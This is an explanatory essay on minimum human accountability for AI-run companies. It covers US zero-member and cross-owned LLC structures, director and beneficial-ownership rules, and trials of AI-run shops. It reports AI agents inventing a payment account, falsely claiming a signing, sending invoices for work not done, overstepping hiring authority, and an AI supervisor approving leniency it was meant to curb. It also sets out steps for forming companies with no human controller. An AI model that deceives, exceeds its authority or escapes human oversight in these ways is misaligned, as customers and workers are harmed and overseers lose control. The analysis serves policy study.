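# Minimum human accountability for companies run by AI

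## What it means for a person to answer for an automated company

An automated company is one in which AI agents, rather than people, decide and carry out ordinary business. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. Such agents already order stock, set prices, interview job applicants and send invoices. Lawmakers are now deciding whether a company may exist without a person who answers for what it does. Delaware has a draft Artificial Intelligence Company Act, and Argentina has a bill for automated companies that has started an argument over who should go to jail if such a company commits a crime. Both were still undecided in late 2026.

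### The company as a legal person

A company is a legal person, so it can do in its own name much of what a human being (a "natural person" in law) can do. It can own a van, rent a shop, borrow money, hire staff, sue a supplier and be sued by its customers. The van belongs to the company, not to the people behind it. The company's owners put in money and take the profits. They are called shareholders in a corporation and members in a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US form that runs mostly on an agreement among its members. Directors or managers decide what the company does and owe it duties of care and loyalty. In a small firm, one person often fills both roles.

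Owners have limited liability, which means they can lose what they put into the company but do not owe its debts. Someone who puts $10,000 into a company that then burns down a $1 million warehouse loses the $10,000. The warehouse's owner can usually collect only what the company has. Courts make exceptions, chiefly for owners who use a company as a front for fraud or mix its money with their own. Banks and landlords often get around the rule by asking the owner for a personal guarantee.

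Limited liability protects people only as owners, though. A manager who defrauds a customer, or a driver who runs somebody over on a delivery, is personally liable and can go to prison, whatever company they work for. When people run a company, there is usually a person who committed the harmful act. Most of the difficulty with automated companies comes from the lack of such a person.

### Control, oversight, liability and accountability

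People discussing who is "responsible" for an AI system tend to mix up four ideas. Control is the power to decide. Human oversight is a person's practical ability to see what a system does, understand it and stop it. Liability is the obligation to pay for harm. Accountability means being identifiable, having to explain what happened, and facing a penalty for it. The distinctions hardly matter in a corner shop, because the shopkeeper has all four.

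Now suppose that an AI agent runs a company selling phone chargers online.

- An anonymous founder chose the product and can change the agent's instructions, but she never looks at the results and nobody can trace her. She has control.
- A technician at an outside contractor watches the agent's activity and can switch it off. He has no say in the business and owes its customers nothing. He has oversight.
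- An insurer has agreed to pay if a charger starts a fire. It has liability.
- A man whose name stands in the public register as director has never logged in, but he must answer the regulator's letters and risks a fine or a ban if he cannot. He has accountability.

Each of the four can exist in a company without the other three. If a charger burns down a house, the insurer pays, the technician carries out the shutdown, the director receives the summons, and the founder who picked the charger continues as before. The director can be penalized but has nothing useful to explain. Lawyers call such a person a nominee, meaning someone who holds a post in name while another person makes the decisions.

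Better identification of the software does not close this gap by itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap", in which the technical protocols that agents use to identify themselves can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it used. The paper proposes a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person. But a company is also a legal person, so the registry could lead an investigator only as far as a company.

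### Why propose a threshold

An accountability threshold is the least human involvement and legal exposure that the law requires before a company may operate. A low threshold might require only a name and a postal address, while a high one might require a director who can stop the software and can go to prison. The case for having any threshold starts from how ordinary penalties affect a company with no people in it.

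Fines and damages do very little to deter a company that has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose the warehouse fire has a 1% chance of happening, and some precaution would rule it out. Let *p* be that probability, *H* the harm ($1 million) and *A* the company's assets ($10,000). For everyone taken together, the precaution is worth buying if it costs less than *pH*, or $10,000. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is *pA*, or $100. If it cares only about profit, it will spend no more than that on the precaution.

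That problem is much older than AI, but automation plausibly makes it worse. Agents make it cheaper to start and run a business, and an operator who loses one thinly funded company can load the same software into another. In a human-run company, the driver and the manager fear being punished themselves, even when their employer has nothing to lose. An automated company may have no such person, and its software can't be jailed.

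Many offences, including fraud, require proof that the accused knew, intended or recklessly disregarded something. When a company is on trial, courts generally look for that state of mind in a director or employee and attribute it to the company. If an AI agent made the decision, a prosecutor has to show that the people who set it up were at least reckless, or persuade a court that a model's internal processing counts as knowledge, and both look difficult.

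Some scholars would tie the demand for a responsible person to the risk an AI system poses. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that borrows from medieval English law on animals. It sorts AI systems by risk and by whether somebody can be held to account for them. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips, was a fairly low-risk system with an obvious owner. The "wolves" are high-risk systems with no identifiable owner, and the three recommend regulation that keeps them away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that would identify each agent's owner and permissions.

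There are reasonable arguments against requiring a human. The law already punishes companies as entities: courts fine them, regulators withdraw their licences, governments bar them from public contracts, and many regulatory offences don't require a guilty mind. A large automated company would have plenty to lose. Weinstock himself, according to Harvard Magazine, suggests treating agents that can't be traced to a person much as the law treats corporations, with industry-funded insurance pools or public compensation funds to pay victims. Requiring a human also costs money, because anyone who risks prison over software's decisions will want to be paid for it. That expense is hardest on the tiny ventures that agents make possible. Blycha and colleagues have a related worry that if whoever deploys an agent is strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, and has no practical way to manage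 or insure that risk, they may not use agents at all.

Another objection is that the human may not help. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that studies AI agents by letting them run real businesses, says in its profile on the site of its investor, Y Combinator (*Andon Labs*), that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage."

Insurance solves much of the liability problem. If the law required the company that burned the warehouse to carry $1 million of cover, an insurer that could judge the risk would charge for it, and the company would again have a reason to buy the precaution. However, insurance doesn't make anyone explain what happened, and it does little about a person who deliberately uses an agent to cheat. The objection that the humans would be useless is strongest against nominees. It is weaker against people with the knowledge and means to intervene, such as those Andon Labs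 keeps on hand in its own shop.

### What AI-run businesses have done so far

The best-documented early trial is Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in 2025. For about a month, a version of Anthropic's Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers online and dealt with customers by text message. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius lost money. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at the Simpsons' fictional home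 address. Its instructions called it the owner of the vending machine, but software cannot legally own property.

Newer models and better tools improved the business considerably. By December 2025, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), it had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weekly losses had largely disappeared. Anthropic had also installed a second agent as "CEO" to impose discipline, but that agent approved Claudius's requests for financial leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared an underlying model and many of its blind spots. This is some evidence against relying on one AI system to supervise another built on the same model.

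People caught the agents' legal mistakes. Both agents were ready to contract for onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and backed off when a colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to hire. Claudius also had no access to a payment system, so a human checked each purchase.

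Andon Labs went further in April 2026 with Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired staff by remote interview. The founders helped with permits, which Luna "sometimes struggled with", according to co-founder Lukas Petersson, quoted in SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). After five months the balance was $61,186, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*. Based on the figures in etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), revenue was roughly $20,000, and the AI model alone cost about as much.

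The legal arrangements are more instructive than the accounts. The shop is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs wholly owns, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs signed the lease itself and formally employs all the workers, with guaranteed pay. Had it left the lease and the hiring to the subsidiary and the shop failed, the landlord and staff would have had claims against a company with no assets. Andon Labs also runs a monitoring system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff to breaches.

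In August the company announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that humans reviewed and carried out what headlines presented as the first firing by an AI boss. Andon Labs had also told Luna to look up an attendance policy that it had written and lost track of. Luna at first recommended only a formal warning. It changed its recommendation after a staff member asked whether the worker was "really the right fit", which Petersson conceded was "a leading question", as The Indian Express reports from *Time* magazine's reading of the logs. Humans therefore shared control over the dismissal and were solely accountable for it. In June, by contrast, the employee at the counter had no authority to sell mugs to two visitors while Luna was offline.

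Andon Labs also signed the lease for a café in Stockholm (PYMNTS, 2026, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*) and put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge. The agent secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Within about a month, it had also spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget against $5,700 in sales (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The café nonetheless passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Petersson cited such inspections when he told *Fortune*'s Kristin Stoller that agents now run businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His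 claim seems overstated, judging by the San Francisco logs.

Trials with less supervision have gone worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a trial that gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. A person who did that knowingly would be committing fraud. Requiring a guilty mind leaves a gap here, because software made the decision and the people behind it had asked only for profit. The experimenters voided the invoices at once, but nothing in the set-up had stopped the agent from sending them.

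Andon Labs published the newest comparable trial on 5 December 2026. Three current models each started five businesses and ran them for 77 hours without human help. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. The best model on average, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost $89 per business and sold nothing. Three days is a short time to build a business, so the trial is weak evidence of what agents could earn over a year. It does show that an automated business can have so little money that a fine of a few thousand dollars would exceed everything it owns, as it would for any of these 15.

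Commercial founders are giving AI agents control of larger sums. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes an agent coordinating a budget of roughly $500,000 to build a biotech laboratory for two entrepreneurs in Helsinki. The agent buys instruments and instructs contractors. An investor quoted in the same article met the founder of a start-up that had a drug in animal testing and no employees. Both ventures still have human founders, whom a court or regulator could find and question.

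## The US company with no members

US law may already allow a company with no human owner or manager. Shawn Bayern (2014), a law professor at Florida State University, set out the argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. Bitcoin had let a program hold and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name. Bayern argued that an LLC could supply most of what the program still lacked: the ability to sign contracts, own property and go to court. One of his examples is a network of vending machines whose software pays people in bitcoin to restock them. With no owner to take a profit, the network might charge less than its competitors.

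In Bayern's scheme, the LLC is the legal person, and the software decides what the LLC does. He does not claim that software is a legal person.

### How the founder leaves

An LLC suits this purpose because its operating agreement, a private contract among its members, can set nearly all of its internal rules. The agreement can require the company to do whatever a particular program decides. In a 2019 blog post, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern points out that this is not so unusual, since some businesses already pay their owners according to formulas that only software works out. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, but a court must be able to verify what it decided.

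The simplest version uses one LLC. The founder forms it, adopts an agreement of this kind, transfers the software and computers to the company, and resigns as its only member. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model statute on which more than twenty states have based their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the 90-day rule isn't on RULLCA's list of rules that an operating agreement can't change, and Bayern concludes that the founder can override it in the agreement. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets.

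A version with two companies doesn't depend on that reading. Bayern sketched it in a footnote to *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) and returned to it in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). It has four steps:

1. A person forms two LLCs, A and B, and is the sole member of each. US law allows an LLC to have a single member.
2. She gives both companies the same operating agreement, which puts a program in charge. By default, RULLCA leaves the management of such an LLC to its members, but it lets the operating agreement govern the company's activities and how it conducts them.
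3. She has A admit B as a member, and B admit A. LLC statutes require a member to be a "person", and they define that word to include companies.
4. She withdraws from both, as the operating agreements can allow her to do.

A's only member is now B, and B's only member is A. The 90-day period never starts because each company has a member, and the rule doesn't require the chain of ownership to end with a human. If A were the company selling phone chargers, a customer who managed to see its ownership records would find B, and B's records would lead back to A.

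Corporate law has a partial defence against circular ownership. In Delaware, a subsidiary can't vote shares it holds in a corporation that controls it, which stops the parent's directors from using those votes to keep themselves in office. The typical LLC statute has no equivalent, but one would make little difference, since the program's authority comes from the operating agreement and neither company ever needs to vote.

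Lynn LoPucki (2018), a law professor at UCLA when he wrote *Algorithmic Entities*, calls Bayern's one-company version "questionable" but thinks the two-company version is probably possible under the LLC law of nearly every state. He also tested whether a corporation could do without human directors by forming BA 230 Corporation in Delaware with a charter that replaced the board with an LLC. Delaware issued the charter and later accepted an annual report that named no director. This shows that the registry wasn't checking for a human, but it is fairly weak evidence that the structure is valid, because a filing office can accept a form without ruling on the company behind it.

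### Why criminals might want one

LoPucki expects algorithmic entities, his name for companies with no human controller, to be most successful in crime. A program can already extort money without a company by encrypting people's files and collecting the ransom in bitcoin, but it can't easily spend the money in the ordinary economy, where landlords, banks and suppliers want to know who they are dealing with. If it posed as a human, the false identity might be exposed at any moment. An LLC would give it a genuine identity, and a program that controlled one could form as many more as it liked.

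LoPucki thinks the absence of people makes matters worse. Conscience or fear of prison usually restrains even a crooked manager to some extent, but a program may have neither. A program is also easy to copy. Some jurisdictions form a company within an hour, and some charge as little as $70, so a court that closed one company could leave identical ones running elsewhere.

The founder has a motive too, because she could tell the program to maximize its returns, withdraw, and let it work out how. If the program later committed fraud, LoPucki thinks prosecutors might be able to convict her only of recklessness in launching it. Civil liability is harder to escape. Bayern wrote in 2014 that the designer of a dangerous system would probably remain liable for negligence, since limited liability doesn't cover a person's own conduct. This would help a victim only if somebody could find the designer.

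Bayern sees little new danger in this. He argues, in a passage LoPucki quotes, that a program could already do much the same with the help of one willing person or company. He is right about what the program can do, but this doesn't answer LoPucki's point about deterrence, because the police can arrest a collaborator, who may also lose his nerve.

LoPucki's forecast is more speculative than his legal analysis. Writing in 2018, he named IBM's Watson as software that could run a complex business. There is now better evidence that agents will misbehave in pursuit of money, such as the false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' trial. A company with no owner also has to pay its own bills, and there is less evidence that an agent could manage that. All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' latest trial lost money. A founder could get around this by leaving the company a large endowment.

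### Whether a court would accept it

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that courts would refuse to recognize a memberless LLC. In Bayern's account, Scherer relies partly on New York's statute, which describes an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member should stop being an LLC. He also argues that recognizing a memberless LLC would be absurd, because the legislators who wrote rules about members and managers expected human beings to be ultimately in control.

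Bayern has good answers on the definitions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another part of the statute lets an LLC go without members for a time. Virginia and RULLCA both allow people to form an LLC before it has any members and keep it "on the shelf" until they need it. Bayern concedes that an empty company waiting for an owner is different from one that trades indefinitely, but these provisions show that legislators had thought about LLCs without members. Even if a court found that the company had dissolved, dissolution only begins the winding up, which can take years and which the program might carry out itself.

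On absurdity, Bayern asks who would sue and what they would want. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that a robot controls the LLC. It isn't clear that they have any legal claim. If the seller sues, should she get the house back and also keep the money? Bayern thinks a judge would see no reason to undo the sale.

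The example somewhat favours him because nobody in it has suffered a loss. A court might be less lenient if the plaintiff had been burned by a faulty charger and the company had no money. Dissolving the company wouldn't compensate her either, but she would have a strong reason to challenge the company's structure and pursue whoever set it up.

Bayern's main reply is that a ban on memberless companies would achieve little, since an LLC can have members with no power. He imagines one with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision, but 20 have been paid extra to promise that they will always vote no. At most 980 will approve, so the program stays in charge. Four friends could do the same with less trouble by requiring unanimity and signing contracts not to interfere. If courts would accept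 these companies, Bayern sees no reason for them to object to one with no members.

An LLC with no members differs little in control from one with powerless members, but the two differ somewhat in accountability. An investigator can find and question a powerless member. A member can also ask a court to dissolve an LLC that can no longer carry on as its operating agreement intended, and RULLCA doesn't let the agreement remove that right. Bayern acknowledges this risk, but notes that courts rarely grant such requests and suggests that the founder have members promise not to make them. Arguing that the two kinds of company are equivalent could also backfire, because a judge who agreed might reject both. An accountability threshold that required every LLC to have a human member would be easy to meet with people who have no control over the company.

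### Which state's rules apply

Bayern needs only one state to agree with him, because under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state that registered a company governs its internal organization wherever it trades. This includes who the members are, who manages the company and what they owe one another. The usual justification, which the US Supreme Court gave in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), is that a company would otherwise face conflicting demands from different states.

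If 49 states required every LLC to have a human member with the power to switch off its software, a founder who disliked the requirement would form her LLC in the fiftieth and do business in the other 49. Those states would lose the registration fees and still have the company operating there. As long as the requirement is part of company law, any founder can choose the weakest version in the country.

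LoPucki argues that competition between governments keeps the minimum level of human accountability low. States and small countries sell company registrations, and in the mid-2000s the proceeds made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenues. A legislature that adds restrictions risks losing registrations, and the restrictions may accomplish nothing, because founders can register elsewhere. Existing companies can also move without relocating their operations, by merging into a company elsewhere, selling it their assets or converting to another state's law. LoPucki surveyed eight foreign jurisdictions and found that six allowed companies both to arrive and to leave by at least one of these methods, while China and Japan allowed none. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders when it was formed, and several also required a human director or representative.

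LoPucki gives the example of ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities. A program that set up a copy of its company in each could expect one copy to survive on average. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one does not impose a ban is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

A ban also has to be enforceable, but governments often can't tell who controls a company. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms failed to ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. LoPucki therefore wants governments to make companies disclose their beneficial owners, in addition to banning control by algorithms. He also calls for direct regulation of advanced AI and automatic international tracing of money, but he doubts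 that any of these measures will come in time.

A federal law would avoid the problem of competition between states, because a founder couldn't escape it by choosing another state. LoPucki was pessimistic about that too, and cited an estimate that gave an earlier ownership-disclosure bill a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the law did not end anonymous ownership of them. This suggests that LoPucki underestimated the chance of Congress passing such a law but was right about how hard such rules are to sustain.

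### What a host state can still demand

The internal affairs doctrine doesn't exempt a company from the ordinary law of the places where it trades. A host state can tax the company's business there and prosecute its crimes. It can also require the company to register, pay fees and appoint a local agent to receive legal papers. The authorities can seize any property the company has in the state.

These powers have limits. A host state can't dissolve a company that another state created. Registration is also a mild requirement. Bayern observes that companies often fail to register, and that the main consequence is that they can't sue in the state's courts until they do. A company that sells only digital services and keeps its money in bitcoin may have nothing in the state to seize.

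Some states apply parts of their company law to companies formed elsewhere. California applies rules on matters such as shareholder meetings and the election of directors to outside corporations that operate mainly in California. LoPucki thinks such rules would barely affect a company run by software, which has no real shareholders or directors for them to protect.

A more promising option is for a host state to make human accountability a condition of doing business there. It could refuse a licence to any company, local or not, that fails to name a person with the power to stop its software. LoPucki notes that states may exclude outside companies or impose conditions on them, as long as they don't interfere with interstate commerce, but have generally chosen not to. A licensing rule that treated local and outside companies alike would probably be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge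 than one aimed at outsiders. It would work best for businesses with premises to inspect, such as shops and cafés, and worst for those that exist only online.

### Whether the route is still open

It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a memberless or cross-owned LLC run by software. Bayern cited no such case in 2019. Such companies could exist even if no court has ruled on one, because operating agreements are private and a founder can name a false member.

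It is also unclear whether any state has amended its LLC statute to prohibit the technique. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, but these don't obviously affect an LLC that is itself the legal person and owns the software. By contrast, Vermont created a type of LLC that can use blockchain technology for all or part of its governance, and Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company Act would create a separate type of legal entity for businesses run by AI.

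*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) proposes that when software has no identifiable owner, whoever first takes control of it should own it, with bounties where the software itself isn't a large enough incentive. That might work for a program running uncontrolled on a cloud server. It fits Bayern's pair of companies less well because their software formally has an owner, so a court would first have to decide to disregard ownership by A and B.

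## Rules that require a human director or a named owner

Many countries restrict companies without people more tightly than US LLC law does. They require every company to have at least one human director or to report which humans own it, and often both. These requirements are the oldest accountability thresholds in company law. Legislators wrote them mainly to combat fraud and money laundering, but they also determine how many people an automated company needs.

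### One human on the board

Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 provides that "a company must have at least one director who is a natural person". Previously, a British company's directors could all be other companies. Squire Patton Boggs' *Companies Act 2006* (2010) explains that the rule took effect on 1 October 2008, and that companies which already had only corporate directors got two more years to appoint a human. A company can still be a director alongside a human, but according to the official notes to the Act, it can't be the sole director.

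The Act sets few requirements for the human director, who must be at least 16 and must not be bankrupt or disqualified from being a director. The director doesn't have to live in the UK, understand the business or spend any time on it. Every director owes the company reasonable care, so one who never looks at what an AI agent is doing may well be in breach, but nobody checks at registration whether a director will meet this duty.

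If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one by a deadline of one to three months. If the company doesn't comply, it and every officer responsible commit an offence. A court can fine them, and in England and Wales it can add up to £500 for each further day the company fails to comply. Officers include any shadow director, meaning a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. A founder who gives the directors orders could therefore be liable too. These sections don't dissolve the company or cancel its contracts.

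Suppose the phone-charger company's only human director dies and the AI agent carries on selling. The company is in breach immediately, but it commits no offence until it ignores an order to fill the vacancy, and an official has to notice the vacancy before sending one. Teacher Stern's *What happens when you are left with a sole corporate director?* finds nothing explicit in the Act or the case law about the period in between. If the dead director was the only officer, only the company can be prosecuted.

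Parliament voted in 2015 to go further and require every director to be human. As of August 2026, that requirement was in force only for limited purposes. The delay makes little difference to automated companies, because they would still need only one human under the full requirement.

The rule has a larger gap, because a UK limited liability partnership (LLP) has no directors (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, 2017). An LLP needs two members, but both can be companies, and they can agree privately to treat a program's decisions as the partnership's own. If the members were UK companies, each would need a human director. If they were instead two American LLCs with no members of their own, the arrangement would apparently need no humans, provided such LLCs are valid.

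A company can't validly appoint AI software to its board. Jung (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Stock Corporations*, considers such an appointment void even where companies can be directors, because no jurisdiction yet treats an AI as a person. A Hong Kong venture capital firm once announced that a robot called Vital had joined its board, but Vital was legally only an observer.

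Swiss law is stricter than British law about what directors must do. Every director must be human, and the board can delegate daily business but not strategy, the main features of the organization or the monitoring of management. A director who properly delegates daily business to human managers is liable only for carelessness in choosing, instructing or monitoring them. Bayern and colleagues warn that a court might deny this protection to a director who delegates to software, and hold the director liable for the software's decisions as if they were the director's own.

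Personal liability would give the director a good reason to watch the software closely, but the owners can weaken that incentive by promising to cover the director's losses. Bayern and colleagues conclude that software could then, in practice, make even the decisions that the law reserves for the board, as long as the owners find a director who is comfortable with this. But the owners' promise wouldn't help with a criminal conviction.

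Swiss law also rules out the circular ownership that Bayern found possible under US law. A Swiss corporation can't own all its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary, because nobody could vote at the annual meeting. A Swiss foundation has no members, but it must have at least three human trustees, and the government supervises it.

In Germany, scholars have argued since 1915 about whether a company can continue to exist after losing its last owner. The prevailing view is that it can, but only until somebody winds it up. One objection is that a company without owners has no body that can make decisions. Bayern and colleagues think this objection is much weaker once software can make them, but the company would still need a human director.

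French law lets one company sit on another's board. Article L.225-20 of the Commercial Code requires the corporate director to name a human representative, who has the same civil and criminal liability as if they were personally a director. This achieves most of what the British rule does, because a court has a person it can summon.

Delaware requires every member of a corporation's board to be a natural person. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2017) criticizes this rule, arguing from work with Todd Henderson of the University of Chicago that specialist service firms would often make better directors than individuals. The rule is easy to avoid. LoPucki's test corporation replaced its board with an LLC, and a founder who forms an LLC instead of a corporation doesn't need a board.

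### Counting directors and keeping them within reach

One human can satisfy section 155 for any number of companies. In December 2025 a British minister told Parliament that the most active appointments linked to one individual was 1,008, and possibly more if that person had also used other names (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Directors*, 2025). Someone who split a 40-hour week equally among 1,008 companies would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

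Ireland and India limit how many companies one person can direct. As of 2025, Ireland's Companies Act 2014 generally set the limit at 25, and India's Companies Act 2013 set it at 20, of which no more than ten could be public. Some companies don't count toward the limit, for example those that can prove a real and continuous link with economic activity in Ireland, or dormant companies in India.

A director at the Irish limit would have a little over an hour and a half per company in the same working week. Time per company is a crude measure of attention, since a director with a single company may ignore it, and one with 60 subsidiaries of the same group may know them all well. But a cap does make nominees scarcer. That may matter more as agents make companies cheaper to run, because the supply of willing humans could become the main limit on how many automated companies one operator can have.

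Other rules require a director whom the authorities can reach. Singapore requires at least one director who ordinarily lives there. India requires one who has spent at least 182 days of the year in the country. Ireland requires one who lives in the European Economic Area, unless the company has a €25,000 bond, which can cover certain fines and penalties if the company doesn't pay them. The bond solves part of the judgment-proof problem without involving a human, although €25,000 is small compared with a loss such as a warehouse fire.

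The UK does not require companies to have a resident director. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, sampled 209,431 active companies and found that 17.8% had no UK director, which implies about 900,000 companies on the whole register. It also found that companies with only foreign directors were 17 times more likely to have been moved to a default address by Companies House, the UK registrar. Companies House usually does this because somebody has fraudulently used another person's home or office as the company's address.

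Tax Policy Associates (2025) therefore proposes that every UK company have a UK director or a UK agent who is accountable for the accuracy of its filings. We can't tell from the figures on where suspicious companies are how many of them a residence rule would stop. A fraudster abroad could pay a British resident to take the post.

### When nobody owns enough to count

Rules on beneficial ownership look past the directors to the people behind the company. A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, through whatever chain of other companies. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gives banks and similar firms a procedure for identifying one:

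1. Look for any person with a controlling share of the ownership. Countries may set the line themselves, usually at 25%.
2. If there is nobody, or some doubt, look for any person who controls the company by other means.
3. If there is still nobody, record the person who holds the position of senior managing official.

Suppose five friends each own 20% of the phone-charger company. An AI agent runs it, and the sole director is a retired neighbour who gets £500 a year for signing forms. No friend's stake reaches 25%, so the bank next looks for someone who controls the company by other means. If one of the friends can rewrite the agent's instructions, she probably controls the company and the bank should record her. But if the friends have locked the instructions so that nobody can change them, the bank reaches the last step and records the neighbour, who has no stake in the company and makes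 none of its decisions.

The UK register handles the same company differently. Companies must report each "person with significant control" (PSC), meaning anyone who has more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or has significant influence over the company in some other way. The UK rules don't default to a senior manager when nobody qualifies, so the five friends' company would state that it has no PSC, which is at least more honest than naming the neighbour.

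Lowering the percentage doesn't help much. Five equal owners hold 20% each, which is below a 25% threshold, and eleven hold about 9% each, which is below a 10% threshold. UK law has better protections against deliberate splitting. If the friends have agreed to vote together, the law treats each of them as holding the combined 100%, and if they hold the shares for a hidden founder, it treats the shares as hers. Both rules work only if someone discloses the arrangement or an investigator discovers it.

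The United States briefly used a similar test. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, a beneficial owner is anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. A friend who could rewrite the agent's instructions would probably have had to give the government her name. In August 2026 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, made the 2025 exemption for domestic companies permanent and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*, FinCEN cited privacy, the burden on businesses, and its other ways of obtaining the information.

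The exemption covers 99.9% of businesses, and the deadline for the deletion is February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). Illinois, 19 other states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the rule. Two county prosecutors have brought a separate case to save about 15 million records, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*.

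The Act itself looks fairly secure. Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) notes that in October the Supreme Court left in place an appeals court ruling that upheld it. If the states win their lawsuit, domestic companies might have to report again, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemption stays in force in the meantime.

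For now, somebody who forms a US company to house an AI agent doesn't have to report its owners to FinCEN. New York's own disclosure law for LLCs applies only to those formed outside the United States. Banks are the main remaining check, because a separate FinCEN rule still requires them to ask business customers about their owners. A company that keeps its money in bitcoin can avoid that check too.

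### Directors who sell their names

According to the South China Morning Post, a 2012 joint investigation by *The Guardian*, the BBC and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found 28 people, most of them British, acting as nominee directors for more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each. They sold the use of their names on official documents. Under Ireland's cap of 25 directorships per person, leaving aside its exceptions, the same companies would have needed at least 860 directors.

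Nominee directorship is often legal. *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services*, guidance from the UK tax authority HMRC, calls it "a legal business arrangement" and notes that the register lists nominees like any other director. Anyone looking up the phone-charger company would see the neighbour's name and have no reason to doubt that he ran it.

Neville Taylor's case shows what can happen when a company with a nominee director fails. The Insolvency Service's *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies* reports that a firm called Atherton Corporate paid him £266,914 to become sole director of more than 400 companies, or less than £670 each. Twelve of them had stopped trading but had not yet gone into liquidation. Their last accounts showed combined assets of almost £8.3 million, but by the time of liquidation their estimated assets were £676,169.

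Taylor had made little or no attempt to secure the assets or the records. He accepted that his conduct was part of a scheme to undermine insolvency law, and in January 2025 he began a nine-year ban from running companies. There was a named person to punish, but punishing him didn't recover the missing £7.6 million or reveal where it went.

Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use muppets to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes another pattern, which occurred 23 times. The same woman usually directed a company for a few months, then a resident of the Philippines replaced her, and the company soon disappeared from the register. A British creditor who wanted to question the last director would have had to look abroad.

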